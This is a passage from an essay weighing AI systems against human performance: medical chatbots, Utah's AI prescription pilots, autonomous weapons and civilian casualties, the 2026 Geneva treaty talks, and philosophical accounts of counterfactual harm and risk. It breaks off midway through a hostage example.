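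People with a physical illness and no doctor can usually still look up information. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, also from 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than the control group, partly because they left out important details. Today's chatbots are much stronger than the ones in this trial and may be better at asking for missing details. Still, a developer who wants to claim that its chatbot is better than having no doctor should test whether ordinary users do better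 with it than with an internet search.

A chatbot will also attract people who would otherwise have seen a professional. Suppose that seeing a therapist improves depression scores by 7 points more than waiting does, and using the chatbot improves them by 3.5 points more. Each user who had no other option gains 3.5 points, and each who gives up a therapist loses 3.5. The chatbot then does harm overall if more than half its users would have gone to a therapist. If therapy improved scores by 10.5 points more than waiting, that threshold would fall to a third. Even if the average user benefits, a few people could be seriously harmed, and trials can't settle the ethical question of whether benefits to others can justify that harm.

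The main objection to the argument is that the shortage of care isn't fixed, because governments decide how many clinicians to train and pay for. England began training thousands of additional therapists in 2008, so training more clinicians is the kind of practical alternative Demsetz wanted included in the comparison. A health ministry choosing between chatbots and therapists would be wrong to compare the chatbots with no care. Cheap chatbots might even deepen the shortage by giving ministers an excuse not to hire, although this political prediction needs its own evidence.

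But someone who is depressed now can't wait for a government to train a therapist, and banning the chatbot wouldn't produce one. A regulator deciding whether to let such people use the chatbot can reasonably compare it with no care, provided she checks who else will use it.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing the access argument on real patients. In December 2025 it began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression without a doctor's visit. The system asks about the patient's health and other medicines and looks for warning signs. It refers problems to a human clinician and otherwise sends the renewal straight to a pharmacy. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4.

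Supporters quoted in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) expect the greatest benefit in rural areas with few doctors. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz blames patients' failure to take their medicine for more than $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. That figure covers patients who stop for any reason, including side effects and forgetfulness, so easier renewals could prevent only part of these costs.

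Physicians' groups, including the Utah Academy of Family Physicians, object to the lack of human involvement. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes the academy as saying that the state is moving ahead "without the necessary guardrails". N. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told the magazine that he didn't see the pilot as a major concern. There is also a legal dispute, because state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

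Utah's main safeguard is to have doctors check the AI closely at first and then less often. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients as they come in and the next 1,000 after the fact. The law firm Dinsmore instead describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10 percent. The pilot covers 192 drugs, so if the limit is 250 patients in all, doctors will see an average of about 1.3 patients per drug before the AI starts working alone.

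In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots, covering acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). In the acne pilot, an AI from Nolla Health can issue a first prescription, which is harder than renewing one because no doctor has already made the diagnosis. To limit possible harm, the state restricts the AI to a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, checks decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then reviews a weekly sample (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

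Reviews of this size can catch a system that is often wrong. But if doctors find no mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and if they find none in 500, it could still be as high as 0.6 percent. That may be good enough for acne cream but not for a drug that can kill when combined with another. Comparing the system with doctors also requires knowing how often busy doctors make the same mistake when they renew prescriptions.

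A doctor's review also cannot show whether the pilots improve access, because the reviewers see only the people who used the AI. Some of these patients would have run out of medicine without it, while others would have seen a doctor who might have noticed a new problem. Utah could find out by offering the service to a random half of the patients whose prescriptions are about to expire, then counting missed doses and hospital visits in both halves.

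## Would autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers do?

Armies cannot randomly assign villages to be attacked by soldiers or by autonomous weapons, the way Swedish researchers assigned women to screening with or without AI. The case for autonomous weapons therefore depends on an argument about why soldiers harm civilians, supported by surveys and investigations of particular mistakes.

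Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some are decades old, such as anti-tank mines and the Phalanx gun, which can find, track and shoot down missiles approaching a warship. A targeting aid only suggests targets, and a person decides whether to attack. It is fair to compare a targeting aid with the same military staff working without it. For an autonomous weapon, the comparison could be with a rifleman, a bomber crew or someone flying a drone from another continent, who make different mistakes.

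### Arkin's argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, set out the best-known argument for such weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). It has four premises:

1. Soldiers break the laws of war and make fatal mistakes out of fear, anger, exhaustion and a desire for revenge, and training doesn't cure this.
2. A machine need not have these failings.
3. Engineers can eventually build a machine that tells civilians from fighters and follows the laws of war better than soldiers do.
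4. Commanders will use it only in the narrow situations it can handle.

If all four are true, the machine will save civilian lives even though it sometimes kills civilians.

Arkin's best argument for the second premise is that a machine doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him may die if he waits to find out who is in it. A robot can wait, because the army would lose only a robot. But a remotely controlled robot can wait too, and its operator is just as safe. The advantage comes from taking the soldier out of danger, which an army can do while still letting a human decide whether to fire.

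Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors, combine information faster, and avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new evidence to what they already believe. He gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also suggests that robots could watch the soldiers around them and report abuses. That might do some good, but unarmed robots could do it too.

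The third premise is the hardest to establish. Arkin lists "daunting problems", including turning the laws of war into instructions a machine can use and telling fighters from civilians. His prototype ran only in simulation. Software recognises objects far better now than it did in 2010, but whether someone is a lawful target often depends on what he is doing and why. Recognising a rifle, for example, doesn't show whether the man carrying it is a farmer or an insurgent trying to look like one.

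Arkin's conclusion is more cautious than its reputation. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he says that using autonomous weapons may be a moral imperative if they prove better than soldiers, but that this will come "not soon and not easily". He supports a moratorium on deploying them until they meet international standards.

### What the Iraq survey measured

Arkin bases his first premise on a survey that an Army mental health team carried out in Iraq in 2006. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 percent thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. About 10 percent admitted to hitting or kicking a non-combatant or damaging property unnecessarily. Angry soldiers were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

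The results are alarming, but they don't show how often soldiers kill civilians unlawfully. The admissions are about kicking, hitting and breaking property, and most of the other answers are about attitudes. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official who said that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the admissions, which the Los Angeles Times also reported in *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

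The cause of the misconduct is uncertain too. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) said it had not been established that mental health problems lead to ethical violations, and suggested that soldiers may instead become depressed about things they have done. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct best, and that post-traumatic stress did not predict it after controlling for combat. A machine would have an advantage if heavy fighting leads to abuse by making soldiers angry, but it would face the same confusion as soldiers if heavy fighting does so partly by creating more confusing situations.

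Warner and colleagues also provide a rival to Arkin's robot. Halfway through a 15-month deployment in Iraq, officers gave their soldiers a session of 60 to 90 minutes on battlefield ethics, using clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. The researchers compared anonymous surveys of one brigade before and after the training:

| Soldiers who said they | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
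| **Had damaged property without need** | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| **Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant** | 36.0% | 58.9% |

There was no untrained group for comparison, so quieter fighting could explain some of the change, and soldiers may have given the answers they thought their officers wanted after an ethics lesson. Still, this is some evidence for ethics training, a cheap human-run alternative that already exists. Arkin thinks it unrealistic to expect soldiers to follow the law under the strain of battle "even when trained". That may be true of perfect obedience, but neither soldiers nor robots need a perfect record, and the fair comparison for a future robot is a well-trained soldier.

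### Kunduz and Kabul

Investigations of mistaken attacks show a different kind of human failure. On October 3, 2015, an American gunship opened fire on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. CENTCOM (2016), the US military command responsible for the region, found that the crew believed they were attacking an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away.

CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* describes how several safeguards failed. MSF had given US officials the hospital's correct coordinates, and the military had put it on a no-strike list, but the crew couldn't readily consult the list in flight. The hospital roughly matched the target's description. MSF began alerting American officials at about 2:19, but the warning had to pass through several levels of command, and the firing continued until about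 2:38. The investigation found at least 30 deaths, and MSF later raised its count to 42.

In Kabul on August 29, 2021, a US drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. According to CBS News, the military had meant to kill an Islamic State terrorist who was threatening the airport. Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. Two minutes before the launch, the strike team missed evidence of a child at the site. According to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said told reporters that he had studied the data for weeks, whereas the team had only hours.

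Neither investigation found that anyone had set out to kill civilians. Some of Arkin's explanations still fit, since fatigue contributed to the Kunduz strike and the confirmation bias in Kabul closely resembles the scenario fulfilment he describes. But the people who ordered the Kabul strike were not in the position of a frightened soldier at a checkpoint, and using an uncrewed aircraft did not prevent the mistake.

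An autonomous weapon might well have done no better. Having the no-strike list on board could have stopped a machine from firing on the hospital, but it could also have stopped a human crew, and the US military now loads the list onto its aircraft before takeoff. In Kabul, software might have detected the child in time for someone to stop the launch. It might equally have acted on the mistaken identification of Ahmadi as a terrorist and attacked him somewhere else.

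Larry Lewis, who spent years analysing civilian casualties for the US military, reached a similar view from many more cases. He found that troops often mistake civilians for fighters, or attack a real target without noticing the civilians nearby. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018) he argued that having a person make the final decision to fire is a limited safeguard, because that person may have bad information. He has since proposed using AI to warn of unnoticed civilians and to recognise protected buildings. These uses would address the errors in Kunduz and Kabul more directly than a weapon that chooses its own targets.

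### Civilian deaths per what?

We can't tell from two notorious mistakes how often soldiers kill civilians, and armies have no statistic comparable to crashes per mile. The number of deaths is often disputed. MSF's later figure for Kunduz is 40 percent higher than the investigation's minimum, and the US government relied mainly on MSF for both figures. Armies may also deny a mistake at first, or never learn of it. In other places nobody may be left to count the dead, and the two sides may disagree about who was a civilian.

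Choosing a measure of exposure is just as difficult. Suppose 1,000 cars pass a checkpoint and 12 carry attackers. Soldiers fire on eight cars, four carrying attackers and four carrying civilians. A machine fires on 18 cars, 12 carrying attackers and six carrying civilians.

Civilian cars per shooting: 4 ÷ 8 = 50% for soldiers, 6 ÷ 18 ≈ 33% for the machine

Civilian cars per 1,000 cars: 4 for soldiers, 6 for the machine

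The machine looks a third better by one measure and 50 percent worse by the other. It also stops eight attackers whom the soldiers let through, and who might have killed civilians elsewhere. Counting only shootings leaves out a soldier's decisions not to fire, which may be the most important thing he does for civilians.

Conditions vary between battlefields at least as much as they do between roads. If a Phalanx gun has never hurt a civilian while shooting down missiles at sea, that is almost no evidence of how a weapon would behave in a crowded city. Enemies also adapt. If fighters learn that a machine doesn't fire on anyone carrying a child, some of them may carry children, and the machine's old error rate will no longer apply.

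Armies could publish better figures on civilian casualties than they do. In 2013 Lewis reported, from classified data, that drone strikes in Afghanistan were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. One might have expected the opposite, since drones can watch a target for hours at no risk to their operators. Perhaps the drones had harder missions or their operators had less training. Outsiders can't tell without the records, and a government that wants to defend autonomous weapons by comparing them with soldiers ought to publish those records.

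### Does the law allow the comparison?

Under the laws of war, the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to each attack, so an army cannot offset one unlawful attack with several careful ones. For example, an army that has correctly identified 19 hospitals still may not bomb the twentieth. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians.

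The law leaves room for honest error. According to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), the inspector general found no violation of the law and no evidence of criminal negligence in the Kabul strike. In the Kunduz case, the US commander concluded that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but not that they had committed a war crime. CENTCOM said that term is typically reserved for intentional acts.

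This weakens the step in Arkin's reasoning that treats better compliance with the law as equivalent to saving civilian lives. Civilians also die in lawful attacks. The inspector general found no violation in the Kabul strike, so a count of violations would record it as zero, although ten civilians died. A machine might break the law less often than soldiers and still kill more civilians if it carried out more attacks in which the law tolerates some civilian deaths.

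Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires the states that joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but conducts its own legal reviews. Both kinds of review test whether a weapon can be used lawfully, not whether it would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A weapon that can comply with the law may therefore pass even if good troops would have killed fewer civilians. It fails if nobody can aim it at a specific military target, even when the alternative is badly trained troops who would have killed more.

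The law does call for a comparison when a commander chooses how to attack. The duty of precaution covers the choice of weapon, so a commander with two lawful ways to destroy a target should take feasible steps to choose the one likely to harm fewer civilians. If an autonomous weapon were lawful, available and demonstrably safer for a particular attack, this duty would be a strong reason to use it. Arkin makes a similar point about the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which has urged armies to use precision-guided bombs in cities but wants a ban on autonomous weapons. The two positions are consistent because the group's objections to autonomous weapons are not only about the number of deaths.

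### Responsibility and dignity

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. The programmer may have been unable to foresee what it would do, the commander may have been unable to control it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so a good safety record wouldn't solve the problem.

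Arkin replies that a human must always bear responsibility for these machines, as for any other weapon, because the machines have no moral agency. He would hold scientists, policymakers and commanders to account as well as soldiers. A state could adopt such a rule and pay compensation, but Sparrow's worry is whether the person held responsible deserves the blame, and a commander who took every reasonable precaution may not. This objection is powerful against a weapon that roams a city for days and learns as it goes, but much weaker against one sent into a small area for ten minutes to attack tanks, because the commander can reasonably foresee what that weapon will do.

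Accountability for human mistakes is also imperfect. After Kunduz, the US military identified 16 people for possible discipline, and measures included reprimands and removal from command. MSF called the punishment "out of proportion to the destruction of a protected medical facility", according to SBS's *US strike on Afghan hospital in 2015 not a war crime*. The Kabul report remained classified, and the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) called for overdue changes to US targeting policy. Still, the Kunduz investigators could question more than 65 witnesses about what they had seen and believed. An army that replaced some of those people with software would need records detailed enough to reconstruct what the software had done.

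Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also object that letting a machine decide that a person should die offends human dignity. They argue that a machine can't understand what a life is worth and won't hesitate out of compassion. Sparrow makes the related argument that killing people this way fails to respect them as human beings.

Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that soldiers who fire a shell from 20 kilometres away or kill in a rage don't respect their victims either. Arkin says that people who call war an inherently human endeavour forget that atrocities are one too. This is a fair reply to anyone who idealises soldiers, but it doesn't refute the view that delegating the decision to kill is wrong in itself, since bad human conduct can't make another wrong acceptable. Someone who holds that view still has to accept that if an autonomous weapon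 would kill 50 civilians where soldiers would kill 100, refusing to use it on grounds of dignity means 50 more deaths. Many of the people at risk would presumably rather have the better chance of surviving.

The ICRC's proposals reflect these differences between weapons. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate.

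### More strikes

A weapon that kills fewer civilians per strike can still kill more in total if governments use it more often. A president who doesn't have to risk soldiers' lives may find it easier to start a war, or to order another strike in an existing one. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes a year and kills an average of 0.4 civilians in each. If autonomous weapons halve the deaths per strike but the army makes three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise from 40 to 60 a year.

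Before: 100 × 0.4 = 40 civilian deaths

After: 300 × 0.2 = 60 civilian deaths

The total is 1.5 times as high. With deaths per strike cut in half, the army breaks even at 200 strikes.

The objection applies to anything that protects soldiers, including armour, cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, and few people want to make war more dangerous for troops to discourage it. Extra strikes may also replace something worse. If the additional 200 strikes meant the army didn't have to shell a town where 50 civilians would have died, it would have killed 60 people instead of 90. Some additional military action might be desirable, such as an intervention to stop a massacre. So the forecast has to cover how the whole campaign would have gone without the weapon, and nobody has good evidence for that.

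Targeting aids can have the same effect, because they can find targets faster than people can. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, said in 2023 that intelligence staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had produced 100 in a day. An army may not strike every target on its list, but a longer list removes one limit on the number of strikes.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had at one point marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that people sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a target before approving an attack. If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Israel's army denied using AI to identify terrorists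 and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check information. By the officers' account, Lavender only suggested targets, but a person who approves a suggestion in 20 seconds does little to correct the system's mistakes.

US officials have said that image-recognition software helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and that people checked its suggestions. Weapons that complete an attack themselves have also reached the battlefield. In Ukraine, once an operator has picked a target, some drones can keep following it after jamming cuts the radio link. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that they had killed anyone in that mode. None of this provides a count of civilian deaths to compare with the record of soldiers doing the same work.

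### The 2026 talks

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and makes senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before use. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack or a weapon to harm fewer civilians than soldiers would.

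Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross called for urgent action, and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric asked for a legally binding agreement, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Halfway through the treaty's review conference in Geneva that November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of such an agreement.

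The conference works by consensus, so a few governments were able to prevent it. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), supporters first proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. At 3:30 a.m. the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

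*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that campaigners called the outcome disappointing, while Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. States made some progress by agreeing to draft a text, but they have not agreed that it will be binding. Experts will continue drafting it until 2028 and will recommend whether it should have legal force, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

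Three days after the conference ended, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026). A treaty on those lines would ban any weapon outside human control, even if it were shown to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

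## Can the lives AI saves make up for the lives it takes?

The regulator's taxi fleet kills six people a year where human drivers would have killed ten, but the six are probably not all among those ten. Some people will die who would have lived if the regulator had refused the licence, and she should be able to explain to their families why she granted it. She could point to the people the fleet saved, but philosophers disagree about whether that is a good answer, and courts mostly ignore it when they decide what a victim is owed.

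### What counts as harming someone?

Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely held definition of harm, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, puts this in terms of the closest possible world, the one most like ours in which the event doesn't occur. A taxi that breaks a man's leg harms him because in the closest world without the crash he walks home. The account uses the same kind of counterfactual as the regulator's baseline, but for one person instead of a city.

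The simple account of harm runs into trouble when something else would have caused the same loss. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob is no worse off than he would have been anyway, so on the simple account Alice hasn't harmed him. Philosophers call this preemption, and according to *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025), many regard it as the most important challenge to the account. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) respond by comparing what happened with a case in which Alice leaves the clubs alone and Eve still does nothing, as she actually did. Bob keeps his clubs in that case, so on their account Alice has harmed him.

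A comparative standard for AI can't always ignore the harm that someone else would have done, because the case for driverless taxis is that human drivers would have killed people without them. But if that harm always counts, a company can excuse a dangerous car by saying that a rival would have launched one just as dangerous. Richens and colleagues discuss two further cases that make a simple rule unlikely. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby stops a better thief from taking $2. In the other, a bystander who can't rescue a captive shoots him painlessly before a torturer can kill him slowly. The thief seems to have harmed Bob, while the bystander seems not to have harmed the captive. Yet the two cases have the same causal structure, so we can't work out which comparison to make from the causal facts alone.

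Omissions raise a different problem. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him, even though Batman only failed to do him a favour. Hanna accepts the implication, provided that Batman would otherwise have handed the clubs over, and thinks the harm is small. Richens and colleagues avoid it by measuring harm against a default action. Nobody is obliged to give presents, so the default is to give none, and Batman does no harm. A shop clerk who withholds clubs from a customer who has already paid does cause harm, because the default is to hand them over.

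So if the regulator refuses the licence, she either harms the people the taxis would have saved or merely fails to help them, depending on what she owed them. Her job is to protect people on the roads, so she is more like the clerk than like Batman.

Wingårdh (2026) argues more radically, in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, that in most ordinary cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event. If he is right, there may be no fact about which ten people human drivers would have killed. That would make it hard to justify telling a particular family that their daughter would have lived. It is less of a problem for the regulator's forecast, because she can expect ten deaths without the fleet and six with it even if nobody could ever say who the ten would have been.

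### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Treatments with the same average outcome can cause very different harms. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of those who catch it. Treatment A cures 60 percent of the patients who would otherwise have died and has no effect on anyone else. Treatment B cures 80 percent of all patients and kills the other 20 percent. With either treatment, 80 of every 100 patients survive.

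| Of every 100 patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| **Recover, and would have done so untreated** | 50 | 40 |
| **Recover only because of the treatment** | 30 | 40 |
| **Die, and would have died untreated** | 20 | 10 |
| **Die, but would have recovered untreated** | 0 | 10 |

Treatment B kills 20 people, but ten of them would have died of the disease, so on the simple counterfactual account it harms only the other ten. Those who think Alice harmed Bob may want to count all 20. Treatment B also saves ten more people than treatment A, so the same number survive under both, and someone who cares only about the number of survivors has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer A, because it kills no one who would have lived without it.

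Researchers can't tell the two treatments apart by counting survivors in a trial. With either one, 80 percent of treated patients would recover, against 50 percent of untreated ones. Given those figures, the share of patients killed by the treatment could be anywhere from zero to 20 percent. At 20 percent, everyone who dies under treatment would have recovered without it, and everyone the disease would have killed survives. No patient can be both treated and untreated, so researchers need to know how the treatment works to narrow the range.

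The same gap exists in trials of medical AI. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers than those without it, but the totals can't show whether the software also led some of them to dismiss tumours they would have spotted unaided. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) addresses this problem for software that narrows an expert's options to a shortlist. It counts an error as harm only if the expert would have been right without the software, and shows how to estimate or at least bound that harm from ordinary data under certain assumptions. A designer can then look for settings that keep the average harm below a chosen limit.

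Richens and colleagues also propose acting on the difference by giving harm extra weight, which they call "harm aversion". With any harm aversion at all, treatment A beats treatment B. For the taxis, the answer depends on how many of the six victims would have died anyway, perhaps because they stepped into the road too late for any driver to stop.

If none would have: 10 saved ÷ 6 harmed ≈ 1.7

If two would have: 8 saved ÷ 4 harmed = 2

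If four would have: 6 saved ÷ 2 harmed = 3

The fleet saves a net four lives in every case. But a regulator who gives a death the fleet causes 2.5 times the weight of a death it prevents would license it only in the last case, and she would be relying on a number that no crash database contains.

### Fewer deaths, different victims

Regulators can at least find out which groups the victims are in. Koopman and Widen quote the transport researcher Noah Goodall, who says that automated cars that kill 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians "may not be acceptable", even though they save 900 lives overall. In Koopman and Widen's own example, automation halves road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus.

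The two examples provoke different objections. Goodall's simply transfers risk from people inside the car to people outside it. The school-bus case is shocking partly because somebody could surely fix the fleet. A fleet that kills only beside school buses has an obvious defect, so the regulator is really choosing between this fleet and a repaired one. To test our views on redistribution alone, we have to suppose that no repair is possible. The case against the fleet is then less clear, because refusing it would mean twice as many deaths, including those of some children.

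Self-driving cars can also shift risk in ways that nobody would notice. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a patent for a car that, when it is between a large truck and a small car, moves towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, this would shift some crashes from truck drivers to drivers of small cars, none of whom agreed to it.

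Waymo's published figures show that injury crashes fell steeply for pedestrians and cyclists as well as overall, so they don't present a conflict like Goodall's. But other systems may reduce harm overall while increasing it for some groups, and the main ethical theories lead to different conclusions about those systems.

### Adding up lives

The simplest answer is to add up the gains and losses of each option and choose the one with the best total. Utilitarians do this with well-being, and on their view Goodall's car is a great improvement. Refusing it would spare 100 pedestrians, but 1,000 other people would die, each with as much to lose as any of the pedestrians.

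The standard objection is that adding up benefits to different people can justify almost anything. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing many people a mild headache. If headaches add up, we should let Ann die when the number of people spared is large enough. This is a good reason not to weigh deaths against trivial benefits, such as a slightly faster taxi ride. The objection is weaker when lives are at stake on both sides, because each of the 1,000 occupants has as strong a claim as each pedestrian.

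Fairness is the harder problem. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Goodall points out that a car programmed to minimise damage would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet to avoid one without, since the helmet makes survival more likely. The total harm is lower, but the careful rider suffers for the other's carelessness. A utilitarian can reply that such a rule would discourage helmets and so lead to more deaths in the end. That may be true, but it seems to miss the rule's unfairness to the helmeted rider, which would remain even if nobody else ever heard of the rule.

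### Killing and letting die

Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. If so, six deaths that the fleet causes might outweigh ten that it could have prevented. The usual test of this view is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people would divert the trolley but would not push a large man in front of it to stop it, although either act would kill one person to save five.

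The bystander kills someone whether by pushing the man or by throwing the switch, so the moral difference can't lie only in killing versus letting die. One common explanation is that pushing the man uses his body as a means of saving the others, whereas the person on the side track dies as a side effect. The taxi fleet resembles the switch because the six deaths play no part in saving the ten people.

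The distinction also doesn't apply well to the regulator. Without the fleet, drivers whom the state licensed would kill ten people. She permits killings whichever way she decides, so it is hard to see why she should prefer the option with more of them. The company differs because its cars kill six people, and it would kill nobody if it stayed out of the city. That gives it a special duty to find and repair faults in its cars, even if it doesn't give the regulator a reason to refuse permission.

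The distinction matters more for how a car behaves in a crash. Germany's ethics commission accepted automated driving if it reduced total harm, but rejected trading one life for another when a crash is unavoidable. Koopman and Widen suggest a similar rule. Once a crash looks likely, the car may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but may not steer into anyone who was not already in danger. If a car carrying three passengers is heading for a tree, it may not swerve into a pedestrian to save them.

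The rule is easy to state and protects bystanders who gain nothing from the car. But over thousands of crashes, it would let some passengers die to save a smaller number of pedestrians. Most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, so each might be safer if every car swerved.

### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists take up that thought without adding different people's gains together. On this view, associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is right if one can justify it to everyone it affects. One compares the strongest complaint any one person could make against each option, and chooses the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. Ann's complaint about dying is stronger than anyone's complaint about a headache, however many people have headaches.

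When an action only creates a risk, contractualists disagree about when to hear the complaints. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, would hear them beforehand (ex ante), when each person faces only a probability of harm. Others would hear them from the standpoint of whoever ends up hurt (ex post). Rüger explains the difference with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of these vaccines:

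- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 saves everyone except 1,000 children whose names we already know.

Suppose that a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0. Before anyone falls ill, vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, while vaccine 1 is worth 8, so every child is better off getting vaccine 2. Frick therefore chooses vaccine 2, although about 1,000 children will die. He rejects vaccine 3, under which 1,000 children will also die, because it offers the named children nothing. Someone who judges by outcomes chooses vaccine 1, because some child will die under either of the others, and that child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

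If we judge by prior risk, a taxi fleet that makes everyone a little safer is easy to justify. Goodall's car is harder to justify because some people only walk. Suppose that 10 million people in a country of 100 million never travel by car, and that everyone is equally likely to be one of the 100 extra pedestrians killed.

Extra risk to each person who never rides: 100 ÷ 100 million = 1 in a million

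Reduced risk to each person who rides: (1,000 ÷ 90 million) − 1 in a million ≈ 10 in a million

A rider's complaint against banning the car is ten times as strong as a walker's complaint against allowing it, so on this approach the car is permissible. If the walkers were a smaller group who suffered all 100 deaths, their complaint could be the stronger one.

Rüger's main objection is that this approach makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You can let him shoot the one person whose box won't stop a bullet, or let him shoot at the other 25. Their boxes will stop the bullets, but flying glass will disfigure them, reducing each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so any hostage might be in the weak one.

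Let him shoot the weak box: 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62 for each hostage

Let him shoot the others: (25/26 × 9.5) + (1/26 × 10) ≈ 9.52 for each hostage

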